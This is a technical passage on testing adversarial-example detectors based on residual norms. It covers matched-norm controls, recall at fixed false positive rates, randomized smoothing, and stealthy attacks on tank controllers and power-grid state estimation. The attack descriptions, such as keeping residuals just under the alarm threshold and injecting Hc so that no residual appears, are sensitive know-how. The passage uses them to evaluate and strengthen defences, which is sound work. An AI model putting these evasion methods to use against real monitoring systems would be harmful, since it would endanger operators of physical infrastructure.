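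Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. An estimate based on about 100 false alarms is accurate to within roughly 20%. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 inputs if the rate is 1%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. Inputs recorded close together also share the same light, temperature and interference, so 10,000 frames from one evening mostly give the false positive rate for that evening's conditions.

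Results also vary between training runs of the same autoencoder. Blakely trained each detector from five random starting points and found that the autoencoder's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.039 on average and 0.125 in the worst case. A single run can therefore make a design look much better or worse than it is.

### A control with the same norm

A detector can do well on all these recordings and still fail to distinguish an attack from a harmless disturbance of the same size. The matched-norm control tests for this by using shuffled attack perturbations as benign noise. The shuffled perturbations should leave the classifier's answer unchanged. They should also keep values within their valid range, because clipping would make the control smaller than the attack.

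Controls of this kind go back at least to *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). Feinman's team pointed out that nobody knew how random noise would affect the attack-trained detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017). In its own tests, Feinman's team counted both normal and noisy images as benign, and it illustrated the noisy images with handwritten digits whose noise was as large as the attack's perturbation. The team's detector, which used the classifier's internal features and uncertainty instead of a norm, reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST.

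Mixing clean and noisy images makes the control weaker. Suppose half of the benign inputs are clean and the other half contain noise with the same norm as the attack. A norm score that separates attacks perfectly from the clean half, and not at all from the noisy half, has an AUROC of 0.75. That looks respectable, but recall at a false positive rate of 1% is about 2%, because at most 2% of the noisy inputs can exceed the threshold and the attacks have the same distribution of scores as those inputs.

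A benign class made up entirely of matched noise makes the test much stricter, and the results are easy to misread. The idealised detector in the previous section caught an attack with an L2 norm of 1 in 99% of cases when the noise level was known. A shuffled version of that attack triggers an alarm just as often, because the score depends only on total size. If the tester counts shuffled versions as benign and raises the threshold until only 1% of them trigger an alarm, recall also falls from 99% to 1%, although the detector is the same.

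Ordinary noise at a known level tests whether the detector responds when something is added to the input, while the matched control tests whether it can distinguish what kind of thing was added. A poor result on the control matters more if harmless disturbances of that size are common in service, and only the benign recordings can show how common they are.

### A range of attack sizes

The tester should run each attack at a series of limits, from an epsilon too small to fool the classifier to one that the detector catches easily, and record at each limit the share of attacks that change the classifier's answer and the share that raise an alarm. Metzen and colleagues plotted their results this way, with the classifier's accuracy under attack on one axis and the attack's detectability on the other. Readers can see from the plot whether the attacks that escape detection are also the ones that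 fool the classifier.

Operators who care about wrong outputs most need to know what share of attacked inputs fool the classifier without raising an alarm. This share can be estimated from the success rates measured in the *NoiSec* experiments and the idealised detector's recall. The gradient attacks, with a norm of 0.28, fooled the classifier on about half of the images it had got right, and the detector would catch only 3% of these attacks. C&W, with a norm of 0.74, fooled the classifier every time, but the detector would catch 65% of the attacks. It would catch practically every universal perturbation, which had a norm of 2.17. If detection doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds, the smallest perturbations cause the most unnoticed errors, on about half of the attacked images compared with 35% for C&W. A test that used only perturbations with a norm of 1 or more would not reveal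 these errors.

The series should include attacks that spread their changes and attacks that concentrate them, because L1 and L2 rank the two differently. It should also include an attacker who knows about the detector. Metzen and colleagues built such an attack by giving the gradient method two goals at once:

(1 − σ) · classifier's loss + σ · detector's loss

The attacker tries to maximize this sum, where σ sets the weight on evading the detector, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Against a norm threshold, the attacker can replace the second term with the negative of the residual's norm. The tester has to try several values of σ at each epsilon, since too much weight on evasion produces an attack that no longer fools the classifier. Metzen and colleagues also had to cut the attack's step size to a quarter of its usual value before the method worked, so a failed first attempt is weak evidence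 that a detector is robust.

### From a false positive rate to alarms per day

The tester should set the false positive rate before looking at recall, based on how many alarms the operators can investigate. A detector that scores 10 inputs a second makes 864,000 decisions a day. At a false positive rate of 1% it raises 8,640 false alarms a day, and at 0.1% it raises 864. If the operators can investigate only three a day, the rate has to be about 3.5 in a million. Blakely's detectors decide only every 30 seconds, so at a rate of 0.1% they raise about three false alarms a day.

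When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if recall is good. Suppose an attacker alters 100 of a day's 864,000 inputs, and the detector has 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It raises about 8,700 alarms, of which 60, or one in 145, are genuine.

An operator might react only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, that rule would cut them from 8,640 a day to about one. But an hour of strong interference produces long runs of false alarms, which the rule barely reduces. An attacker who alters a single input also never triggers it. The tester should apply any such rule to continuous recordings instead of estimating its false alarm rate by multiplying probabilities.

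Measuring recall at a low false positive rate also requires enough benign inputs to estimate that rate accurately. If a tester sets the threshold so that one of 100 benign inputs raises an alarm, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.24% to 5.5%. With two alarms among 250 benign inputs, the range is 0.25% to 2.9%. Published tests of norm scores have used samples of about these sizes.

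### NoiSec's test with equal norms

*NoiSec* uses a pure matched-norm control, with 250 attacked and 250 benign CIFAR-10 images for each attack. The researchers compared NoiSec with MagNet's L1 score and output comparison, and set every detector's threshold to keep the false positive rate within 1%.

The table gives each detector's recall. NoiSec's recall is for the version the paper recommends, which models benign features as a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

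| Attack | L1, white-box | Output comparison, white-box | NoiSec, white-box | L1, transferred | Output comparison, transferred | NoiSec, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.8% | 0.8% | 96.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 76.4% |
| Basic iterative | 0.8% | 1.2% | 99.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 86.8% |
| Projected gradient | 1.2% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
| JSMA | 0.8% | 0.4% | 80.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 31.2% |
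| C&W | 0.4% | 22.8% | 59.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 12.8% |
| Universal | 0.4% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| Backdoor | 1.2% | 32.4% | 89.6% | | | |

The L1 score detected one to three of the 250 attacks in every test, and 27 of 3,250 (0.8%) overall. A 1% limit on false alarms allows at most two in 250 benign samples, which is also 0.8%, so the L1 score did no better than chance.

This result was likely, because the test gave the attacks and the shuffled patterns equal norms, but it was not certain. The detector measures the residual, not the perturbation, and the autoencoder could have removed more or less of a shuffled pattern than of an attack. On these images, the autoencoder evidently did not treat the two differently enough to help the detector, so the L1 norm of the residual carried no information beyond the size of the perturbation.

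The test leaves out sensor faults and missing data, and it does not show how many of the attacks a detector could distinguish from ordinary camera noise. Recall on the universal perturbation was only 0.4% in this test, but the idealised detector catches nearly all perturbations of that size when it only has to separate them from noise of a known strength.

NoiSec's results show that AUROC can be misleading. The paper reports an AUROC above 0.852 for every transferred attack, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector caught only 31.2% of JSMA attacks and 12.8% of C&W attacks. Under white-box attack, the AUROC was always above 0.954, but recall for C&W was only 59.2%.

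### Two WiFi datasets

In the WiFi paper, Shahriar and colleagues tested a newer detector, NoiFi, which compares the residual's features with those of shuffled copies of that residual. They used two WiFi datasets. UT-HAR records seven human activities, such as sitting down and walking, with 90 × 500 readings per input. RoboFiSense records eight movements of a robotic arm, with 360 × 360 readings per input. They used 100 perturbations per attack, with shuffled versions of these as the benign class. The table shows the white-box results, with recall at a false positive rate of about 1%.

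| Dataset | Attack | MagNet, AUROC | MagNet, recall | NoiSec, recall | NoiFi, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR | Fast gradient sign | 0.980 | 98% | 29% | 45% |
| UT-HAR | Basic iterative | 0.821 | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| UT-HAR | Projected gradient | 0.729 | 3% | 99% | 99% |
| UT-HAR | Universal | 0.578 | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| RoboFiSense | Fast gradient sign | 0.979 | 30% | 27% | 100% |
| RoboFiSense | Basic iterative | 0.548 | 4% | 100% | 100% |
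| RoboFiSense | Projected gradient | 0.474 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| RoboFiSense | Universal | 0.931 | 51% | 95% | 100% |

MagNet caught between 3% and 6% of the adversarial inputs from the two iterative attacks, not much better than chance. It beat both newer detectors by a wide margin against the fast gradient sign attack on UT-HAR. A high AUROC does not guarantee high recall, however. Against the fast gradient sign attack, MagNet's AUROC was 0.98 on both datasets, but its recall was 98% on one and 30% on the other.

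NoiFi's recall advantage over NoiSec is smaller than Shahriar and colleagues report. They give an average improvement of about 97% under white-box attack, but the recalls in their table average 81% for NoiSec and 93% for NoiFi. For transferred attacks, they report a 147% improvement, but the averages are 77% for NoiSec and 89% for NoiFi.

MagNet's high AUROC in some rows is more puzzling. If its score depended only on the norm of the perturbation, matched norms should give an AUROC near 0.5. With 100 samples in each class, chance would keep the figure between about 0.42 and 0.58. The two iterative attacks on RoboFiSense are within that range, and so, just barely, is the universal perturbation on UT-HAR. The other five results are far above it. When the universal perturbation on UT-HAR came from a substitute network, the AUROC was 0.381, below the range, so the attacked inputs tended to score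 lower than their shuffled versions.

One possible explanation is that the score was not a norm. The paper calls the baseline "MagNet" and does not state, in its text or appendix, whether this means the L1 score or the output comparison. Matching the norms would not hold the output comparison at 0.5.

If the score was a norm, the autoencoder may have responded differently to the two patterns. Shuffling a fast gradient sign attack rearranges its plus and minus signs but keeps the size of the change the same at every position, so any difference in the residual's norm must come from the autoencoder's output or from clipping. The attacks may also have been too large for the autoencoder to handle normally. An L2 norm of about 130 on UT-HAR means a typical change of 0.6 per reading, while the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. In the paper's adaptive tests, where readings run from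 0 to 1, no change exceeds 0.15, so the main tests used either a different scale or much larger attacks.

A tester can find the cause by computing the AUROC twice, first from the norm of the change that reaches the detector and then from the detector's score. If the first AUROC is 0.5 and the second is not, the autoencoder or the scoring method is the cause. If the first is above 0.5, something like clipping has spoiled the control.

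Shahriar and colleagues also replaced the shuffled perturbations with other kinds of benign noise and measured how well each detector separated this noise from the basic iterative attack. Impulse noise replaced about 1% of the readings with random values, and burst noise added random patches of, for example, 5 × 5 readings.

| Benign noise | MagNet, AUROC | NoiSec, AUROC | NoiFi, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
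| Shuffled perturbation | 0.821 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian | 0.774 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Impulse | 0.774 | 0.936 | 0.986 |
| Burst | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.979 |

The paper describes MagNet as degrading under impulse noise, but its AUROC was identical under impulse noise, Gaussian noise and a third kind of noise. Identical results from such different kinds of noise are suspicious, and the paper does not explain them. Taken at face value, they show no drop in performance when the benign noise changes. NoiSec, whose model of benign features comes from Gaussian noise, was the detector that lost accuracy.

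Even without this oddity, the experiment would be weak evidence about false alarms from sensor faults, because the AUROC of a norm score depends on how strong the tester makes the benign noise. As the impulses get stronger, the test goes from easy to impossible for a norm detector. Only measurements from real receivers can show which strength is realistic.

The paper gives MagNet's recall for the transferred fast gradient sign attack on RoboFiSense as 0.058 in the text but 0.570 in the table. Recall over 100 attacks must be a whole percentage, so 5.8% is impossible and the table is probably right.

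### A simulated plant and a real one

Blakely's October 2026 study has the advantage of using data from a working plant and a false positive rate that he fixed in advance. He applied nine disturbances to recordings from the plant, the sodium test loop. He applied seven of them to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical process with 53 channels, which lacks the equipment for the other two.

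Each disturbance had four levels of severity, scaled to each channel's normal behavior. The first stayed within the channel's usual variation, the second spread over its allowed range, the third was concentrated near the ends of that range, and the fourth could go beyond it. This scaling serves the same purpose as a series of epsilons, but works for sensors that measure different things. The simulator's limits on how fast a channel may change differ between channels by a factor of up to 5,201, partly because the units differ. A single epsilon would be meaningless for such data, and a norm of the raw readings would depend almost entirely on the channels with the largest values.

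Two of the 11 detectors closely resemble a norm threshold. One uses an autoencoder, and the other uses principal component analysis (PCA), which rebuilds the readings from the patterns that account for 95% of their normal variation. Both take the reconstruction error at each sensor, adjust it for that sensor's usual spread and average the 30 largest values. The score therefore ignores small errors at the other sensors and falls between an L1 and an L-infinity norm.

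Each figure in the next table is the best recall within a group of detectors, measured at the second severity level and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classical group contains PCA and three other statistical methods, and the neural group contains the autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings.

| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
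|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples moved together | 1.00 | 0.12 | | |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes, as an operator might make | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Sensors held at abnormal values | 1.00 | 0.10 | | |
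| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A builder who tested only on the simulator would expect a neural detector to catch every sample of the drift with dropouts, but on the plant the better of the two neural detectors caught 10%. The detectors' ranking carried over somewhat better than their recall. At this false positive rate, about 22% of detector pairs switched order between the two processes. Blakely cautions that the study does not show that simulation itself caused the gap, because the two processes also differ in kind.

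For the sensors held at abnormal values, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.9652, but neither neural detector caught more than 10% of the disturbed samples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. PCA had an AUROC of 1.0000, so it can have missed hardly any. Since PCA and the autoencoder reduce their errors to a score in the same way, the difference must come from how well they estimate the normal readings. Improving that estimate may therefore help a poor norm detector more than changing the norm. However, this result covers only one disturbance, and Blakely did not tune the autoencoder's settings.

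A recall of 10% per sample can still be useful against a long attack. An hour-long disturbance covers 120 samples, so the detector raises about 12 alarms, compared with an average of 0.12 in a normal hour. At the same recall, the detector has only a 10% chance of catching an attack on a single input.

Every group failed completely on replay attacks, on both processes. The attacker replaces live readings with genuine earlier ones, so a score based on how unusual the readings look does not detect the attack. Tests that use only added perturbations would not reveal this weakness.

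Blakely also tried a plain limit alarm, which goes off when a sensor's reading leaves its allowed range. It raised no false alarms, but its median recall was zero at the first three severity levels and 10.9% at the fourth. Any norm detector should beat this baseline, which takes almost no computation to run.

The case of drift with dropouts is the closest these three studies come to missing data, but the dropouts are part of the attack, so the recall of 1.00 in the table counts as a success. The same readings from a failing sensor would set off false alarms. None of the three studies includes a norm score computed on accidental gaps, so none tests the claim that missing data causes false alarms. Testing it with Blakely's recordings would mean counting the dropouts as benign, inserting them as often as the plant's sensors fail, and reporting how many alarms a day they add.

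## What an undetected small attack can still do

Small attacks that the detector misses can still make an ordinary classifier fail. In the *NoiSec* experiments, perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.28 turned about half of the correct answers into wrong ones. An operator could pair the threshold with a classifier that withstands small perturbations, so that the detector has to catch only the large ones. MagNet's reformer was an early attempt at this.

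### Matching the threshold to the classifier

Suppose no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the classifier's answer for a given input. The classifier and detector together are then safe on that input if the detector flags every perturbation with a norm of R or more. If it misses some of these, an attacker can use one that might change the answer.

The largest perturbation that passes the detector can exceed the threshold. If the noise and the autoencoder's error have a combined norm of e and the threshold is τ, a perturbation in the opposite direction can have a norm of up to τ + e and still pass. For a 32 × 32 colour image with noise of 0.05 and a 1% false positive rate, that is 2.85 + 2.77, or about 5.6. An attacker who can't see the noise is limited to a norm of about 1, the size that the idealised detector catches 99% of the time. Both figures assume that the attack doesn't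 change the autoencoder's estimate of the clean input.

The threshold and R must also use the same norm. An L1 threshold only loosely limits the L2 norm. On this image, a perturbation with an L1 norm of 4 can have an L2 norm anywhere from 0.07 to 2.

### Certified radii

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier a guaranteed R. The system adds fresh Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let s be the standard deviation of this added noise and p the probability of the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

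R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

In the proof, the worst classifier that still gives the same p is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance r towards that boundary lowers the share of copies with the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s), which stays above one half as long as r is below R. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from the input to an ordinary classifier's nearest error, whereas for a smoothed classifier it gives a guaranteed minimum.

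With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Benign noise of 0.05 has a norm of 2.77, almost five times as large. This noise does the smoothed classifier little harm, since it only raises the total noise from 0.25 to about 0.255. The danger is that a detection threshold high enough to tolerate it also lets through attacks with norms larger than R.

With s = 0.25, raising p enough to reach a radius of 2.77 would take about 10²⁹ noisy copies, all classified the same way. Raising s is more effective, but at p = 0.99, s would have to be 1.19, which is more than the whole range from black to white, and noise that strong destroys much of the picture.

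Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. They cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The table shows the share of images that the system classified correctly with at least the stated radius. In the last row, a second smoothed network chose s for each image, and the classifier had extra training.

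| Smoothing noise s | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The zeros appear because the number of samples limits the radius. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2s even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. Choosing s for each image avoids a sudden drop to zero, but at every radius up to 1.25 in the table, one of the fixed values of s does better.

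The next table combines these results with the norm detector's limits for a small image with noise of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Situation | Attack size the classifier must withstand | Share of images with that guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level known, attacker can't see the noise | 1.0 | 28.6% |
| Noise anywhere from 0.045 to 0.06, attacker can't see it | about 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Attacker alters a clean file, detector must tolerate noise | 2.85 | below 3.1% |
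| Attacker sees the noise first | about 5.6 | none |

Even in the best case, the pair has a guarantee for fewer than a third of the images. Sun and colleagues name an earlier model as the best at large radii, and using it may improve the second and third rows somewhat.

The gap is narrower for low-noise sensors and easy tasks. The noise in the Darmstadt collection's raw images has a norm of only 0.59 over 3,072 values, close to the radius of 0.58 in the example. Over the 784 values of an MNIST digit, noise of 0.05 has a norm of 1.4, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a guaranteed radius of 1.25 for 92.0% of the digits.

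In practice, the gap between the certified radius and the norm of benign noise is wider for larger images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3, while noise of 0.05 on a 224 × 224 image has a norm of 19.4. They note that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so the smoothing noise s could increase with resolution. In principle, the radius could then grow as fast as the norm of the benign noise, but the ImageNet experiments used no more smoothing noise than the CIFAR-10 ones.

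### Cost, and a mistake to avoid

A live system can certify the input it receives without knowing the clean original. If the classifier gives the same answer for every input within distance R of the received one, and the original lies within that distance, then the original gets that answer too. The answer may still be wrong, because the classifier can misclassify clean images.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, *RRISE* (2026) estimates, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Keeping up with a camera that records 30 frames a second would take 3,300 such cards. Returning an answer without a radius takes only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, so five cards could keep up with the camera. But with so few copies, the system gave no answer for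 12% of ordinary images, and an attacker can make this happen much more often.

The classifier usually also needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that the certified accuracy of classifiers trained only on clean images falls sharply as the smoothing noise increases. The paper's method avoids training on noisy images and most of the sampling by treating part of the network as linear near the input, so its radii are only as reliable as that approximation. It ran up to 494 times faster on small devices.

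Some operators may want to put the detector inside the smoothing step and discard noisy copies that raise an alarm. This can invalidate the guarantee, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, demonstrate. Suppose the detector discards nine copies out of ten, and 90% of the remaining copies get answer A and 10% get answer B. With s = 0.25, putting p = 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 0.32. But only 9% of all copies were both accepted and given answer A, and only 1% were accepted and given answer B. The valid radius from those two shares is

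(s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) = 0.12

The larger figure is unsafe because moving the input also changes how many copies the detector accepts. In one example, Khilji and colleagues calculated a radius of 0.19 from the accepted copies alone, but the answer changed at a distance of 0.1.

The ordinary formula remains valid if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A threshold on the distance from a fixed point produces a convex set, but a threshold on an autoencoder's residual may not, because the autoencoder's output changes with the input. The simplest solution is to run the detector once, on the received input, without changing the smoothing step. An operator who needs the filter inside the smoothing step should count the discarded copies in the total, as in the calculation above.

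### How much a detector can add

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that there is a limit to how much a better detector can make up for a weak classifier. He calls a detector robust at distance e on an image if the system classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance. He showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that is robust at distance e/2 on the same image and needs no option to reject.

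The new classifier runs the detector on the altered input and, if the detector accepts it, returns the system's answer. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within e/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the system's answer for that one. The search always succeeds because the clean image is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The input it finds is within e/2 of the altered input, and so within e of the clean image, where the system's answer on any accepted input is correct by assumption.

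For a neural network, this search is usually far too slow to carry out, so the result would prove little if a very slow robust classifier were easy to build. Tramèr argues that nobody yet knows how to gain robustness from extra computing time alone, and that a shortage of training data seems to be the tighter limit. He is therefore suspicious of any detector that implies a classifier more robust than any known.

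He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a norm of 1.45, where the best available one reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed to evade them.

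Benign noise of 0.05 has a norm of just under 2.9. Judging by the same figures for the classifiers of 2021, a detector that was truly robust to attacks of that size could be expected to protect only about 30% of CIFAR-10 images.

MagNet's results also fail the check if they are read as a claim about all attacks. On CIFAR-10, against iterative attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.025 (6.4/255), its robust accuracy is at least 86.7%, counting both missed attacks and errors on normal images. This implies a classifier with that accuracy at 3.2/255, but the best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. A reader who knew of this implication in 2017 could have expected the break that Carlini and Wagner published within months.

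Tramèr also proved the reverse: a classifier robust at e/2 can serve as a detector robust at e. The system rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within e/2. Certified radii make this practical, because the system can reject every input it can't certify at e/2. In the CIFAR-10 table, smoothing with s = 0.25 guarantees a radius of 0.5 for 57.0% of images, so it could protect those images against attacks with a norm of up to 1. However, the system would reject or misclassify the other 43% even without an attack.

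Published guarantees closely match this factor of two. Tramèr compares a classifier whose guaranteed accuracy is 39% at 4/255 to a detector that reached 37% at 8/255.

### Slow damage under a residual alarm

Image classifiers treat each input separately, but in a control system the effects of small undetected attacks can add up. Such systems commonly raise an alarm when the residual of their sensor readings becomes too large. Bonczek and Bezzo (2021), in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the standard version, the chi-squared test. At every time step, a model predicts the readings, and subtracting the prediction gives the residual r. The score is

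z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ contains the normal variances and correlations of the residuals. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. With Gaussian noise, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor, so two sensors and a false positive rate of 1% give a threshold of 9.2.

An attacker who knows the model and can overwrite the readings can choose the residual freely and keep its score just below the threshold. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a constant level. The residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds 1.5 cm in either direction. After each reading, the system moves its estimate of the level by 20% of the residual.

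If the attacker always reports a level 1.5 cm above the prediction, the estimate rises by 0.3 cm at every step, and the controller drains 0.3 cm of water to compensate. With one reading a minute, the tank loses 18 cm in an hour without an alarm. The alarm threshold limits how fast the attacker can drain the tank, but not how much water is lost in total. If the operator raises the threshold to 2.5 cm to avoid false alarms, the attacker can drain 30 cm an hour.

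This attack is easy to find by other means, because a normal residual is positive about as often as negative. Ten residuals of +1.5 cm in a row have an average more than nine standard deviations from zero. An absence of alarms can also reveal the attack, since a working detector produces some false ones. Bonczek and Bezzo therefore consider a more careful attacker who triggers alarms at the usual rate. Their monitor checks how much the score changes from one step to the next and how often the direction of the change reverses. They tested it in simulations of a ground vehicle and worked out the worst attack that can escape it.

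The attacker can escape every test of this kind only by making the residuals look like fresh noise. In the tank, residuals with the normal spread and random signs would move the estimate up or down by about 0.1 cm per step. Over an hour, these movements would typically add up to less than 1 cm, compared with 18 cm for the constant residual. But the controller would stop responding to the real water level, so a leak could go unnoticed.

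Other research sets the threshold for noise that is not Gaussian. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare each measurement with a weighted average of recent ones and raise an alarm if the norm of the difference exceeds a threshold. Their formula for the threshold needs only an upper limit on the strength of the noise, and it covers all sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more common than those of some Gaussian distribution. The guarantee against false alarms applies to attackers who act intermittently. Only attacks above a minimum strength are covered by the guarantee against misses, so the operator again has to rely on weaker attacks being harmless.

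Some evidence suggests that very small attacks can do little damage. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) used perturbations computed on a substitute network to try to hide anomalies such as electricity theft from six trained anomaly detectors. For one detector of faults and theft at electric-vehicle chargers, perturbations limited to 0.01 lowered recall only from 92.1% to 91.8%, while those limited to 0.11 lowered it to 83.5%. An attacker with access to the actual detector would probably do more damage at the same limits.

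### Changes that leave no residual

In a power grid, an attacker can make a large change that has no effect on the residual at all. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from more meter readings than they strictly need, and the surplus lets them check the readings against each other. In the simplest case, two lines carry unknown flows and three meters measure line A, line B and their total. The readings z and the flows x are related by

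z = Hx + noise, where H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)

The operator uses least squares to find the flows that best fit all three readings. The residual is the difference between the readings and this fit. If each meter has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, a threshold of 2.58 on the L2 norm of the residual gives a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 30 megawatts to the readings of one or two meters.

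| | No attack | Line A meter altered | Line A and total meters altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, line A | 101 | 131 | 131 |
| Reading, line B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reading, total | 149 | 149 | 179 |
| Estimated flow, line A | 100.3 | 120.3 | 130.3 |
| Estimated flow, line B | 49.3 | 39.3 | 49.3 |
| L2 norm of residual | 1.15 | 18.5 | 1.15 |

If an attacker alters only one meter's reading, it contradicts the other two and raises an alarm. Adding 30 megawatts to both meters that measure line A's power looks exactly like a real increase on that line, so the residual does not change, and it would not change if the attacker added 3,000 megawatts instead.

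In general, the attacker chooses a false change c in the flows and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves by exactly c, and the actual and fitted readings both move by Hc. The difference between them stays the same, so changing the norm or the threshold does not help detect the attack. In the example, an attacker who controls any two of the three meters can hide a change, so the operator must protect at least two to prevent this. Protecting only the total meter is not enough, because the attacker can add 30 megawatts to the reading for line A and subtract 30 from the reading for line B.

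An image detector has the same weakness when its autoencoder copies the attacker's change into the output, and the limit of τ + e no longer holds. The replay attacks that Blakely's detectors missed worked in a similar way. A classifier with a larger certified radius does not solve this problem, because nothing limits the size of the change that the detector lets through.

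## Scores that use the structure of the perturbation instead of its size

A score computed from a residual can't detect a change that leaves no residual, but most attacks on images and radio readings leave one. The residual's norm doesn't account for where the values are, what signs they have or how they vary together. Someone building a detector can use this information to correct the norm for ordinary variation, or replace the norm with a score based on how the classifier responds to the residual.

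### Dividing by the current noise level

When a sensor gets noisier at dusk, the detector can divide the squared norm of the residual r by the value that noise alone would produce:

‖r‖² / (s² · d)

Here s is the current standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of values. If the residual contains only noise, this score averages 1 regardless of how strong the noise is.

In the earlier example of a 32 × 32 colour image, a fixed threshold that tolerated noise of s = 0.06 missed the 8/255 attack when s was 0.05. After the division, the attacked input scores about 1.39, while benign inputs score about 1.00 at both noise levels. A threshold of 1.06 then gives a false positive rate of 1% at either level.

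The estimate of s has to come from data other than the residual under test. If the detector uses the residual's own root mean square, every input scores 1. Another common estimate is the residual's median absolute value divided by 0.674, which a few extreme values hardly affect. With it, an image with four dead pixels scores about 1.38 and the 8/255 attack about 0.95, so the detector would flag the dead pixels but miss the attack.

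If the estimate of s is reliable, this repair prevents false alarms caused by a general rise in noise, and the operator no longer needs a high threshold that misses medium-sized attacks. It does not help against the smallest attacks, most of which go undetected even when s is known exactly. Dead pixels and gaps still cause false alarms.

### Weighting by variance and correlation

Some sensors are always noisier than others, and the errors of neighbouring sensors are often correlated. The Mahalanobis distance, which the chi-squared alarm in the previous section uses, accounts for both.

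Suppose two thermometers hang side by side. Each residual has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 because the same draughts reach both. For a residual (a, b), the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

and a threshold of 9.2 gives a false positive rate of 1%.

| Residual, in degrees | L1 norm | L2 norm | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
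| (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 4.2 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 2.83 | 80 |
| (0, −1.4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 10.3 |

No threshold on L1 or L2 can separate the first two residuals, but the weighted score separates them easily. It is normal for both thermometers to read 2 degrees high, but very unusual for them to disagree by 4. The drawback of this sensitivity is that a drift of just 1.4 degrees in one thermometer also sets off the alarm, as the last row shows.

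An attacker who knows the correlation can choose changes that follow it. If we ignore noise, a change that moves both readings together can reach an L2 norm of 4.2 without raising an alarm, while one that moves them in opposite directions can reach only 0.96. So the weighting helps only if the changes that fool the classifier differ from those the sensors normally produce.

The weights also depend on the noise staying as it was during calibration. If the noise at both thermometers doubles, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 32%, so the builder still has to correct for the current noise level.

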